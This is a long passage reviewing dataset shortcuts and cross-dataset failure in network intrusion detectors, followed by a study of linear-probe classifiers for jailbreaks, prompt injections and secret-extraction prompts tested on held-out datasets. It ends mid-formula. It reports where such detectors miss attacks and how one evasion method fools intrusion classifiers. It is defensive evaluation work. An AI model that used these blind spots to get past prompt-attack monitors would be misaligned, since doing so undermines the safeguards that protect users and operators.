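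Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues (2022), in *Errors in the CICIDS2017 Dataset and the Significant Differences in Detection Performances*, found duplicated and misordered packets and attacks without correct labels. Rosay, Cheval and colleagues (2022), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, also found the faulty connection endings and doubtful labels, along with duplicated columns and calculation errors. Liu's team shares members with Engelen's, but the other two groups are separate, so the evidence of faults in the original files does not depend on one team's judgement.

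Correcting these errors did not lower the scores overall. Engelen and colleagues reported the best results anyone had obtained on the dataset, but tests on other networks are needed to show whether the corrections also help detectors there.

### Six design smells

Programmers call a sign of questionable design a "smell". Flood (2025), in *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, a doctoral thesis that builds on a 2024 paper written with Engelen and others, applies the idea to data. Flood examined seven popular datasets, including CIC-IDS2017, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and UNSW-NB15, and describes six smells:

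- Poor data diversity: an automated tool repeats an attack with fixed settings. In one recording from CTU-13, 97.8% of the malicious flows relate to the same basic scan.
- Highly dependent features: a column predicts the label extremely well but has no connection with how the attack works.
- Unclear ground truth: the makers labelled background activity as an attack, or never explained what a category contains. UNSW-NB15's "Fuzzers" category includes routing traffic that is statistically identical to benign traffic.
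- Wrong labels: in TON_IoT, a dataset of traffic from connected devices, 55% of the working flows labelled as denial of service are DNS requests, the routine lookups of internet names.
- Traffic collapse: a configuration mistake makes the attack fail, so that nearly all its flows look alike. Part of the password guessing in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 went to a closed port.
- Artificial diversity: network problems add meaningless variation, which can make an easy task look harder. Machines had to resend more than 15% of TCP packets in CIC-IDS2017 and 34% in Bot-IoT, whereas the normal rate rarely exceeds 3%.

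Flood stresses that a smell is a warning sign and does not by itself invalidate a result. For example, the time of day can be a sensible input if the traffic follows a real daily rhythm. Detecting failed attacks can also be useful if the labels distinguish them from successful ones. A dataset that is poor for testing intrusion detectors may still be adequate for other research, such as identifying operating systems.

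Few researchers check the data. Flood reviewed 38 papers, most from leading security conferences, that used these datasets between 2015 and 2023. Only three showed signs that the researchers had examined the raw packets, and none mentioned that some of the attacks had failed. Flood had to infer much of this from the papers' methods, because most of the papers include little detail about the data.

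Several smells can have the same effect on a score, and one smell can have several effects. When interpreting a within-dataset result, it is more useful to separate four faults:

| Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Lower it if the errors look random to the classifier, but can raise it if they follow a rule the classifier can learn |
| Leakage | Raises it, through information that would be absent in use |
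| Duplication | Gives repeated rows extra weight, and rewards memorising when copies fall on both sides of the split |
| Low variety | Leaves it correct for that dataset, but the test covers only a few forms of each attack |

Deleting repeated rows removes exact duplicates but doesn't make the data more varied. If an attacker requested the same page a million times, small differences in timing would make every row unique.

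### One web page and two header fields

Flood compared LUCID, a neural network that detects distributed denial-of-service attacks, with a much simpler random forest on the denial-of-service traffic in CIC-IDS2017. LUCID takes ten statistics from each of a connection's first ten packets and looks for patterns across the resulting 100 numbers. The random forest used only three numbers from the same packets: total TCP size, total packet size and duration. Both detectors had an accuracy of 0.997.

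The packets show that every denial-of-service attack in the dataset requested the same page, the Apache web server's default page. As a result, the server's replies totalled within 1% of 11,595 bytes in 97% of the attack flows, and no benign flow had that total. A detector could therefore score almost perfectly by recognising this reply size.

Most of both detectors' remaining errors were on connections that had never opened properly. When Flood removed these connections, the random forest made no errors. The original score of 0.997 had therefore made the task look slightly harder than it was, as if a better model might still improve on it.

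The experiment shows only that this dataset is too uniform to justify LUCID's extra complexity. LUCID's packet-by-packet statistics might well help on traffic with many different pages and connection speeds, but Flood makes no claim either way.

UNSW-NB15 has a fault much closer to the one in the DARPA data. Its protocol and TTL columns alone can separate attacks from benign traffic with 98% accuracy. TTL values depend partly on a machine's operating system, and the machines under attack ran a different mix of systems from those that received benign traffic. D'hooge and colleagues' averaged cut-offs did much worse on this dataset, but this is compatible with the 98% result because their method weights all useful columns equally and leaves out known giveaways.

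Faults like this also affect research on evading detectors. Flood revisited a published method that uses the internals of a neural network to work out how to disguise an attack flow as benign. On UNSW-NB15, the disguised flows fooled a different neural network 79% of the time and a decision tree 17% of the time. When Flood simply changed the protocol, the TTL and a related timing column to benign-looking values, the flows fooled every classifier every time. An evasion method can therefore score very well on UNSW-NB15 without being effective in general.

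One sign of an accidental clue is that it disappears when someone stages the same attack again. The DoS Hulk attack appears in both CIC datasets. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a random forest that used only the initial window size identified it almost perfectly. On CIC-IDS2017, a random forest that used only that column identified none of the Hulk flows.

Repetition can undermine even a test on a supposedly new attack. Flood reconstructed a study of a method for learning an unfamiliar attack from very few examples. The method learned from eight of UNSW-NB15's nine attack categories, plus 100 rows from a sample containing the ninth. But the categories overlap, since the three most common combinations of packet counts in the "Exploits" category also account for 40% of two other categories, and many of these rows appear to describe the same activity.

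With Exploits as the new attack, the method beat an ordinary neural network by about six percentage points. Flood then removed rows that appeared in more than one category, along with some suspicious columns. The advantage fell to 1.5 points, and an ordinary network trained for longer beat the method. Since Flood removed the rows and columns together, the shared rows may explain only part of the drop.

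### Timestamps and recording sessions

When the labels in a staged dataset come from the attack timetable, timestamps can reveal them. If an attack ran from 9:20 to 10:00 on one morning, a classifier with access to the time can identify the attack traffic with little other information. The timestamp is useless in practice, because new attacks will happen on other dates.

CADE is a system for recognising kinds of attack that were absent from its training data. Its developers tested it on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 without removing the timestamps. Flood repeated the test with and without them, on the original data and on Liu and colleagues' corrected version. Each row shows the F1 when the named attack was the unfamiliar one:

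| Unfamiliar attack | Original, with times | Original, without | Corrected, with times | Corrected, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH password guessing | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| DoS Hulk | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Infiltration | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

On the original data, CADE's success on two of the attacks came mostly from the timestamps. Flood describes CADE's performance as severely degraded in every other setup, but the results only partly support this, since CADE recognised two of the three attacks almost perfectly on the corrected data without timestamps. For infiltration, the original labels missed whole stages of the attack and included duplicated benign flows, so the timestamps may have compensated for bad labels.

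These problems persist in new data. CyberFlowIoT-GICAP, a 2026 benchmark of traffic from connected devices, contains 3.6 million flows. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, found that its makers had recorded the benign traffic first and then each kind of attack in its own period. Excluding one attack that diverts other machines' traffic, 99.5% of the attack flows came from a single address.

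Roy and Minu trained several classifiers on 55 columns that describe each flow's behaviour, then added six timestamps. The macro-F1 (the average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for benign flows) of LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, rose from 92.6% to 99.3%. That rise could be chance, because scores on the behavioural columns varied by about eight points between the three random splits. The improvement was much clearer for the attack that diverts traffic, where LightGBM's recall rose from 36% to 99.5% with almost no variation between splits.

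Roy and Minu kept each recording session entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. This guards against near-copies, but it does not stop timestamps from leaking the answer when all the sessions for one attack fall in the same period. The classifiers also differed in how much they benefited from the leak. A linear model gained nothing, because it gives each timestamp a single weight and cannot pick out separate periods, and a neural network did worse on average.

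Although the single attacking address was an obvious shortcut, removing all the address columns lowered LightGBM's macro-F1 only from 88.4% to 88.1%. Other columns may carry the same information.

Recall on one rare attack, in which infected devices hide messages among DNS requests, fell from 28% to zero when the classifiers had only the behavioural columns. Roy and Minu attribute the 28% to the classifiers memorising the attacker's address. But the comparison also removed port numbers and protocol details, so it does not isolate the effect of the address.

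Roy and Minu also measured the effect of splitting the rows at random, which puts flows from one session in both the training and test sets. LightGBM's recall was up to 14 points higher than when sessions were kept whole, but false alarms also rose, and macro-F1 stayed about the same or fell. They conclude that random splitting substantially inflates performance, but their figures show this only for recall.

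### Clues in encrypted traffic

Encryption hides a packet's contents but leaves many header fields readable. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, searched 19 public datasets of encrypted traffic for fields that might give the label away. The datasets are used to identify mobile apps, virtual private network (VPN) traffic and malware, so only some concern attacks. The researchers ranked fields by how much each reveals about the label, corrected for chance, and then judged by hand whether the top fields had a sensible connection with the task.

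The suspect features fall into three groups. Addresses, ports and server names can identify the source directly, and addresses and ports ranked near the top for all three tasks. The starting values of sequence numbers and TCP timestamps identify a particular session, although the differences between successive values can be informative. TTL, window size and checksums depend largely on the network or on the rest of the packet.

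Wang and colleagues blanked out these fields in six of the datasets and measured the accuracy of a neural network and a decision tree. Without addresses and ports, the neural network lost between 1.4 and 5.3 percentage points on five datasets. On the sixth, which covers ten classes of ransomware traffic, its accuracy fell from 39% to 29%. Blanking the other fields usually had less effect and sometimes improved accuracy. Each test used the same dataset for training and testing, so a small loss means only that the remaining fields, some of which may also be shortcuts, predict the label nearly as well in that dataset.

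Window size also changed with network conditions when Wang and colleagues compared traffic from the same apps on a fast, stable connection and on a slow one that lost packets. They measured the change in each field's distribution with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 2.36 for window size and 0.06 for the length of the data in each packet.

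Even so, Wang and colleagues advise against removing every suspicious field from every dataset. The name of the server that an app contacts is reasonable evidence of which app it is, but weak evidence of malware, because malware writers can change it. Addresses may be useful on an industrial network where the machines stay the same for years, provided the detector is only meant to work on that network.

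## Intrusion detectors tested on another network

If a detector gets its near-perfect score from clues found in only one dataset, the score should collapse on traffic from another network. Several research groups have tested this, and scores nearly always fall a long way. The size of the drop depends on the attack, the columns the detector uses, and even which of two datasets it was trained on.

### Two datasets and their corrected versions

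In *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2024), Cantone, Marrocco and Bria used CIC-IDS2017, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and a corrected version of each. Rosay and colleagues had corrected the 2017 data by recomputing the columns from the recorded packets and relabelling the flows. Cantone and colleagues used the same software to correct the 2018 data.

They trained four classifiers to separate benign flows from attacks of any kind. The simplest was linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which multiplies each column by a learned weight and adds the results. The others were a decision tree, a random forest and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. In the within-dataset tests, the classifiers trained on a random 80% of the rows. In the cross-dataset tests, they trained on all the data from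 one year and classified all the data from the other.

The average MCC was 0.946 within datasets and 0.294 across them. The lower figure ignores the minus sign on one result, and restoring it gives 0.274. The table shows the MCC for each cross-dataset test, with the AUC in brackets:

| Trained on | Tested on | LDA | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2018 | 0.33 (0.82) | 0.31 (0.59) | 0.26 (0.67) | 0.36 (0.80) |
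| 2018 | 2017 | 0.39 (0.85) | 0.36 (0.58) | 0.44 (0.76) | 0.42 (0.79) |
| 2017, corrected | 2018, corrected | −0.15 (0.57) | 0.09 (0.53) | 0.09 (0.65) | 0.10 (0.62) |
| 2018, corrected | 2017, corrected | 0.60 (0.92) | 0.01 (0.50) | 0.38 (0.77) | 0.40 (0.81) |

Cantone and colleagues describe accuracy across datasets as "largely commensurate with random chance", with a few exceptions. That description fits the decision tree's AUCs and the third row, but it is too strong for the whole table, where the average AUC is 0.70 and five of the 16 results are above 0.80.

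Part of the loss probably comes from the threshold. LDA trained on the corrected 2017 data had an AUC of 0.57 on the 2018 data, slightly better than guessing, but its MCC was negative, which means it flagged a larger share of benign flows than of attacks. A different threshold could have avoided the negative MCC, but it could not have made a detector with such a low AUC useful.

LDA also had the best single cross-dataset result, an MCC of 0.60, although it was the weakest classifier when trained and tested on the same dataset. Cantone and colleagues suggest that a simpler model overfits less. The table supports this only modestly, because LDA also had the worst cross-dataset result. LDA had the highest average AUC across datasets of the four classifiers (0.79, against 0.76 for XGBoost), but XGBoost had a slightly higher average MCC.

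Correcting the data did not improve transfer between the datasets. For detectors trained on the 2017 data and tested on the 2018 data, the average MCC was 0.31 with the original data and 0.03 with the corrected data. In the other direction, it fell from 0.40 to 0.35. The corrected versions also leave out the infiltration attacks and some doubtful recording periods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the corrections. But errors in labels and calculations were evidently not the main obstacle to transfer. Corrections also cannot add variety that the recordings lack, and in the corrected 2018 data, only 56 of the 105,550 rows for one denial-of-service attack are distinct.

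Cantone and colleagues also tested classifiers that used only a few columns, chosen to be informative about the label without duplicating each other. Classifiers using a single column averaged about 91% accuracy when trained and tested on the same dataset, compared with about 78% for calling every flow benign. The best column was different in each of the four dataset versions. In the original 2017 data it was the variation in the size of the server's packets, and in the corrected 2018 data the initial window size, a suspected shortcut.

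These columns did not work on the other year's data. Averaged over tests with one to 20 columns, the MCC was 0.84 within datasets and 0.15 across them. The cross-dataset average was lower than with all the columns, so a short list chosen from one dataset is not a reliable remedy. Discarding columns might still prevent some overfitting, since most classifiers transferred best with three to five.

### Attacks that transfer in only one direction

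Averaging results over all attacks hides large differences between attacks, so Cantone and colleagues trained separate detectors for 12 attacks, with ten benign flows for each attack flow, and kept the best of three runs. For seven of the attacks, 40 of the 112 cross-dataset results had an MCC above 0.5, while none did for the other five.

Transfer often worked in only one direction. Detectors trained on the original 2017 data to recognize password guessing against an FTP file server did very well on the 2018 data. Those trained on the original 2018 data did well on that dataset but had an MCC below 0.01 on the 2017 data. Cantone and colleagues suggest that in such cases one dataset contains only a narrow form of the attack, while the other covers that form and more.

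The FTP data fit this explanation. In the corrected 2018 version, the two columns that best identify FTP password guessing in 2017 each have a single value across all 190,300 rows of that attack. Flood found that part of the 2018 password guessing went to a closed port. A detector trained on refused connections would probably not recognise guesses that reached the server.

The explanation works less well for LOIC-HTTP, a tool that floods a web server with requests. Detectors trained on the corrected 2018 data identified the 2017 attack almost perfectly, while nearly all those trained on any other version failed. But the 2018 attack appears to be narrower, at least in packet size. Every corrected 2018 attack flow has an average packet size of 140.57 bytes, whereas the averages for the 2017 flows fall into three clusters. The detectors trained on 2018 data may have relied on other columns that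 happened to match, such as the number of packets that mark the end of a connection. If so, success depends on how varied the attack is in the columns a detector uses.

The Slowloris attack, which ties up a server by sending requests very slowly, looked similar in both years. The average MCC for detecting it fell by 39% between within-dataset and cross-dataset tests, compared with 84% for the other attacks. The average gap between the server's packets was one of the two best columns for detecting Slowloris in all four versions of the data. That column may have remained useful because it relates to how the attack works.

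D'hooge and colleagues, who tested the averaged cut-offs described earlier, also studied transfer by attack in two papers from 2023. For *Characterizing the Impact of Data-Damaged Models on Generalization Strength in Intrusion Detection*, they trained 12 kinds of classifier on the 2017 data and tested them on the 2018 data. They varied how much data each classifier trained on, how they scaled the columns, and how many of the most informative columns they removed. The table gives the highest F1 they list for each attack. Two figures in the last column are for separate recordings of the same type of attack:

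| Attack | Tested on 2017 data | Tested on 2018 data |
|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Botnet | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Distributed denial of service | 1.00 | 0.97 and 1.00 |
| Denial of service | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Web attacks | 0.99 | 0.43 and 0.38 |
| Infiltration | 0.91 | 0.18 and 0.43 |
| All attacks together | 1.00 | 0.72 |

Some of these detectors transferred perfectly, so failure on another network is not inevitable. But the table shows the best of many combinations, chosen by their scores on the 2018 data. Without labelled attacks from the new network, someone installing a detector there would not know which combination to choose. The two attacks that transferred worst also had little training data, with only 36 rows of infiltration and about 2,200 rows of web attacks in the 2017 dataset.

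Transfer was harder in the opposite direction, when *Investigating Generalized Performance of Data-Constrained Supervised Machine Learning Models* trained detectors on the 2018 data and tested them on the 2017 data. Password-guessing detectors based on decision trees reached an F1 of 0.89, but only with all the columns and one scaling method. With other settings, the F1 could fall below 0.10. This agrees with Cantone and colleagues' finding that detection of password guessing transfers more easily from 2017 to 2018. No web-attack detector did better than chance.

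The laboratory moved from its own machines to Amazon's cloud between the two years, but detectors can also fail without a change of network. D'hooge and colleagues found similar failures within the 2018 dataset, which contains two recordings of denial-of-service attacks made by the same laboratory on the same network with partly different attack tools. Detectors trained on one recording had an F1 above 0.995 on that recording, but on the other, most had an F1 below 0.10 and did no better than guessing. The main exception was a linear classifier, which transferred in one direction with an F1 above 0.975.

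A low cross-dataset score can therefore result from a different network, a different version of the attack, or both. The distinction may not matter much to someone running the detector, because real attackers choose their own tools and settings. It matters for the comparison with prompt classifiers, because new forms of attack can also appear there when the chatbot's users haven't changed.

### Detectors trained only on normal traffic

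Anomaly detectors train only on benign traffic, so differences between attacks should affect them less. Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Model Generalization for Intrusion Detection*, tested four such methods on the original 2017 and 2018 data. Each trained on 50,000 benign flows and gave higher scores to flows that looked less like them. The conditions favoured transfer because the Canadian laboratory had generated the benign traffic in both years from the same profiles of user behaviour.

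The AUC still fell by an average of 30.45% when the detectors were tested on the other year's data, with the average going from about 0.93 to 0.65. Verkerken and colleagues attribute this partly to a change in the mix of attacks, since the 2018 data had no port scans, which were easy to detect in 2017, and had more infiltration, which had become harder to detect.

However, the attack mix cannot explain most of the fall. On the 2018 test data, detectors trained on benign flows from 2018 had an average AUC of 0.90, while those trained on benign flows from 2017 averaged 0.65. Both sets faced the same attacks, so the gap must come from how they were trained. Benign traffic is probably not the only cause, because the researchers used labelled attacks to choose each detector's settings, but the 2017 benign flows were clearly a poor guide to what was normal in 2018.

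The results also show that F1 can be misleading. The method that transferred best, a one-class support vector machine, draws a boundary around the benign training data and flags whatever falls outside it. Trained on the 2018 dataset and tested on the 2017 one, it had an AUC of 0.77 and an F1 of 0.85. The F1 was high because about 74% of the test flows were attacks and the detector flagged nearly every flow, including more than 99% of the benign ones. Verkerken and colleagues note that thresholds chosen on one dataset did not transfer directly to the other.

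### Data from other laboratories

All these results come from one laboratory's data, so they might reflect how that laboratory builds its datasets. But detectors should transfer more easily between datasets made with similar methods than between datasets made independently. Tests on other laboratories' data can help settle this, but different laboratories rarely compute the same features.

The original versions of UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 have 42 and 75 columns but only six in common, according to *DI-NIDS* (2022), a paper on detectors meant to work across networks. If a detector fails because its inputs are missing or calculated differently, the test does not show how well it can detect attacks on another network. The four datasets that Sarhan and colleagues converted avoid this problem because they share 43 columns that follow NetFlow, a standard format for flow records.

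Layeghy and Portmann (2022), in *On Generalisability of Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, used these four datasets, three from UNSW and one from the Canadian institute. They trained four supervised classifiers on each dataset and tested them on the other three. The average F1 fell from 88% to 32%. Differences in how the columns were defined cannot explain this fall.

They also found that transfer was highly asymmetric, but part of the asymmetry comes from the datasets' different base rates. One classifier, made of many randomised decision trees, had an F1 of 0.95 when trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on BoT-IoT, a dataset of attacks on connected devices. With the datasets swapped, its F1 was 0.05. But attacks make up 99.6% of the flows in BoT-IoT and only 4% in UNSW-NB15, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored higher both times, with 0.998 on BoT-IoT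 and 0.08 on UNSW-NB15.

Layeghy and Portmann report that unsupervised detectors lost less, falling by an average of 28 points, but started from an average F1 of only 70%. They tested these detectors on samples with equal numbers of attacks and benign flows. The supervised classifiers faced very different base rates, so the averages for the two groups are not directly comparable.

Successful transfer between datasets from one laboratory can also be misleading. The same type of tree classifier, trained on BoT-IoT, had an F1 of 0.86 on another UNSW dataset, ToN-IoT. Layeghy and Portmann calculated how much each column contributed to the predictions and found that only the highest TTL value in the flow had any effect. The classifier may therefore have transferred well because the two datasets share an artefact.

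Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, removed the effect of the base rate by drawing equal numbers of attacks and benign flows. They used the NetFlow columns shared by UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which come from different laboratories. When trained and tested on the same dataset, XGBoost had an F1 of 0.997 on UNSW-NB15 and 0.978 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. When trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, it had an F1 of 0.81, with a recall of 87% and an FPR of 27%. When trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and tested on UNSW-NB15, it had an F1 of 0.07 because it missed 96% of the attacks. Unequal base rates therefore don't fully explain one-way transfer.

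The 0.81 depended heavily on which columns Atif and Ali removed:

| Columns removed | F1 within UNSW-NB15 | F1 on the Canadian data |
|---|---|---|
| TTL | 0.997 | 0.05 |
| TTL and packet lengths | 0.997 | 0.03 |
| TTL, packet lengths, window sizes and the server's TCP flags | 0.997 | 0.81 |

The within-dataset score did not indicate which feature set would transfer. Atif and Ali chose the last set because it scored best on the Canadian data, so 0.81 is an optimistic estimate for a network with no labelled data. The improvement is consistent with window size acting as a shortcut, but they removed the TCP flags at the same time, so the two effects cannot be separated.

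They also converted each flow to text and trained RoBERTa, a small pretrained language model, to classify it. RoBERTa also did poorly on the Canadian data. It flagged 78% of the benign flows, and its F1 was 0.66, slightly below the 0.67 that a detector would have scored on this balanced sample by flagging everything.

Mismatched attack labels are another possible explanation. The Canadian attacks are mostly floods and repeated password guesses, while UNSW-NB15 contains quieter attacks such as probes and exploits. Even attacks with similar names can differ, as *DI-NIDS* points out for denial of service. Atif and Ali suggest that a detector trained on the Canadian data may learn to equate attacks with high traffic volume and miss quieter ones. They did not test this. It would explain the low recall on UNSW-NB15, but not why XGBoost flagged 27% of the benign Canadian flows after training on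 UNSW-NB15.

### Results from 2026

Recent studies of other datasets have found similar drops in performance, though their designs vary in quality. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest separately on UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT and tested it on both. Training on UNSW-NB15 gave 95.1% accuracy on that dataset and 38% on ToN-IoT, while training on ToN-IoT gave 99.8% on that dataset and 40% on UNSW-NB15.

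The within-dataset tests used all the available columns, whereas the cross-dataset tests used only the seven that both datasets share. Having less information could explain some of the fall in performance, but it should leave a detector no worse than guessing, and the random forest trained on UNSW-NB15 did worse. Its published precision and recall imply that it flagged 38% of the attacks in ToN-IoT and about 62% of the benign flows, so the patterns it had learned must have been partly reversed in the new data. Differences in traffic could cause that, and so could a mistake in preparing the data, such as giving the same protocol a different numerical code in each file.

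A linear classifier reached 78% accuracy on ToN-IoT, although the paper's abstract gives the impression that every model fell below 40%. This was not a real success, because the classifier flagged nearly every flow as an attack and about 78% of the test flows were attacks.

In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) studied detectors small enough to run on industrial equipment. They trained a decision tree and three small neural networks on Edge-IIoTset, a dataset from a test network of sensors and controllers. All four had an F1 of 0.97 on held-out rows. Their F1 was only 0.18 to 0.28 on Gotham and 0.09 to 0.13 on WUSTL-IIoT-2021, two datasets from other networks of connected devices, when attacks were kept at their natural share of the traffic.

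The WUSTL data lack the TCP flags the detectors had trained on, so Hakim and colleagues filled those columns with zeros. This makes the WUSTL result hard to interpret. Gotham has the same columns as the training data, so its result is better evidence that the detectors failed because of the traffic itself.

Attacks in a staged dataset often go to particular ports, which gives detectors a known shortcut. To prevent this, the researchers had replaced exact port numbers with four broad categories, one of which was "no port". The categories still held enough information for a new shortcut, and the detectors relied on them instead. Packets with no destination port made up 40.5% of the attack traffic in Edge-IIoTset, but only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL.

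Removing ports altogether may not be enough. Hakim and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Bilal and colleagues, that excluded both ports and addresses. Its detectors still lost up to 30 points of macro-F1 when trained on one industrial dataset and tested on another.

### Retraining on the user's own network

A company could train a detector on its own traffic instead of installing one trained on another network. A cross-dataset test would then be harsher than actual use. How much this objection weakens the results depends on how much local data the company needs and whether that data must include labelled attacks.

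Hakim and colleagues tested a cheaper option, which was to adapt the existing detectors with a small labelled sample from Gotham. The outcome varied greatly between models:

| Model | Effect of local examples on F1 |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | No improvement until 14,805 rows, then a rise from 0.17 to 0.64 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.59 with 2,961 rows, but only 0.43 with 14,805 |
| Simple feed-forward network | A rise from 0.26 to 0.29 with 14,805 rows |
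| Convolutional network | No improvement with any sample |

Even the best result is far below 0.97. The update methods differed, so it is risky to conclude that some models adapt better than others. Hakim and colleagues retrained the decision tree on all its original data plus the local rows, so a small local sample may have had little influence, whereas they trained the neural networks further on the local rows alone. They did not train any model from scratch on only the local sample, which is the obvious alternative for a company that has one.

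That alternative might score much higher, since D'hooge and colleagues needed few rows for near-perfect scores within one dataset. But it would be another within-dataset test, and the detector could again be relying on clues specific to one staging of the attacks. The company would also have to obtain labelled attacks on its own network, probably by staging them, which is how the artefacts in public datasets arose.

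Anomaly detectors avoid some of this work because they train on benign traffic. In Verkerken and colleagues' tests, 50,000 local benign flows were enough to reach an AUC between 0.85 and 0.98. The company would still need some confidence that the training traffic contained no attacks, and a way to set the threshold.

Local retraining could therefore plausibly avoid part of the failure, especially where normal traffic differs between networks. The published scores still don't show how well a detector works when a supplier trains it once and sells it to many customers. Local retraining also doesn't solve the problem of attackers who use different tools from those in the local sample.

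### Training on several networks

Every cross-dataset experiment described so far trained its detectors on a single dataset, whereas the leave-one-dataset-out tests of prompt classifiers trained on several. Training on several datasets makes a clue that works in only one of them less useful, and it gives the detector more varied examples of both attacks and normal traffic. A fair comparison would need intrusion detectors that were also trained on several datasets and tested on one left out of training.

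In federated learning, organisations train a shared model without giving each other their data. Cantone and colleagues describe a federated learning study by Sarhan and colleagues that used the UNSW-NB15 and BoT-IoT datasets. Detectors trained only on BoT-IoT had an average F1 of 0.09 on UNSW-NB15. Federated training on both datasets raised the average F1 to 0.91, and training on the merged datasets raised it to 0.96.

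But both networks had contributed training data, so these scores show that one model can learn two networks, not that it can handle a third. Cantone and colleagues found the same limitation in all the federated studies they reviewed, and recommended testing such models on a dataset not used in training. The single-source results may therefore exaggerate how badly a detector trained on many networks would do on a new one. They are also an unfair comparison for prompt classifiers. If a prompt classifier trained on a dozen datasets loses less performance on new data than an intrusion detector trained on one, the wider training data could fully explain the difference.

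## Prompt classifiers tested with whole datasets held out

Fomin, who works at the AI agent security company Zenity, trained prompt classifiers on many public datasets and tested them on datasets left out of training. This avoids the main limitation of the intrusion experiments, where most detectors learned from a single dataset, but scores still fell on the left-out datasets. The fall looks milder than the drop in average MCC from 0.95 to 0.29 for intrusion detectors trained on one year's data and tested on another's, but the measures and the amount of training data differ. It is also much less clear that shortcuts caused the fall in Fomin's scores.

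### The datasets and the test

The benchmark's 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts are harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract secrets, such as a password hidden in a chatbot's instructions. Fomin merged one tiny password dataset into a larger one with the same instructions, which left 17 for testing.

The classifiers are linear probes. In the main experiment, each probe reads the 4,096 activations in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message. Fomin repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-27B and two sizes of Qwen-3.5.

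For the conventional test, Fomin used five-fold cross-validation, which divides all the prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four. Every test prompt then has thousands of relatives, or at least hundreds, from its own dataset in the training data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes those relatives:

1. Set aside one dataset, for example HarmBench.
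2. Train a new probe on the other 16.
3. Use that probe to score every prompt in HarmBench.
4. Repeat for each of the other datasets.

In symbols, if D is the whole collection and Dᵢ is the dataset set aside,

LODOᵢ = Metric(f trained on D without Dᵢ, tested on Dᵢ),

where f is the probe and the metric can be accuracy, recall or AUC. The procedure produces 17 probes and one score for each prompt, always from a probe that had no training on that prompt's dataset. Fomin reports results for each dataset and also a pooled AUC, calculated from all 105,000 scores together. Researchers in other areas of machine learning already used the same protocol, so the new part is its application to prompt attacks.

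### How far the scores fell

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that a random attack scored lower than a random benign prompt rose from about 1 in 250 to 1 in 11 when whole datasets were held out. The chance was about the same for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, which had an AUC of 0.910 on held-out datasets.

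Six of the datasets come with an official test portion, so Fomin could compare accuracy on each with and without the rest of the dataset in training:

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset held out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
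| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, so small gaps mean little. Deepset's official test portion has only 116 prompts, which gives accuracy a margin of error of about seven points, so the gap for deepset could be due to chance.

Results on the remaining datasets varied just as widely. The probe flagged 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, although both consist largely of plain harmful requests. It flagged 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, but the probe for the smallest Qwen model flagged none of them. Reading the activations a few tokens later raised recall on HarmBench from 43% to 65% and lowered it on LLMail, a collection of malicious emails, from 71% to 29%. A developer could not have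 predicted these differences from the cross-validation score of 0.996 alone.

### Learning the source instead of the attack

Because 11 of the 17 datasets contain only one class, recognising a prompt's source is often enough to label it correctly. This raises cross-validation scores, but it doesn't help with a new dataset and may cause errors. For example, with the benign Enron emails held out, most of the remaining emails are malicious ones from LLMail and BIPIA, another injection dataset. The probe may have learned to associate emails with attacks, which would help explain why it flagged 17.4% of the Enron emails. Fomin did not test this explanation.

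The activations contain enough information to identify the source dataset. A classifier trained to do this was right 89.1% of the time from the raw activations and 96.6% of the time from a re-encoded version, compared with 5.6% for guessing. But datasets also differ for legitimate reasons. A password-extraction attempt should look different from a request for bomb-making instructions, so identifying the source accurately does not show that an attack classifier relies on artefacts.

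To look for such reliance, Fomin used the re-encoded activations. They come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. Fomin then measured how much of each feature's weight in the attack classifier survived when a dataset was left out:

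rⱼ = the minimum over i of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

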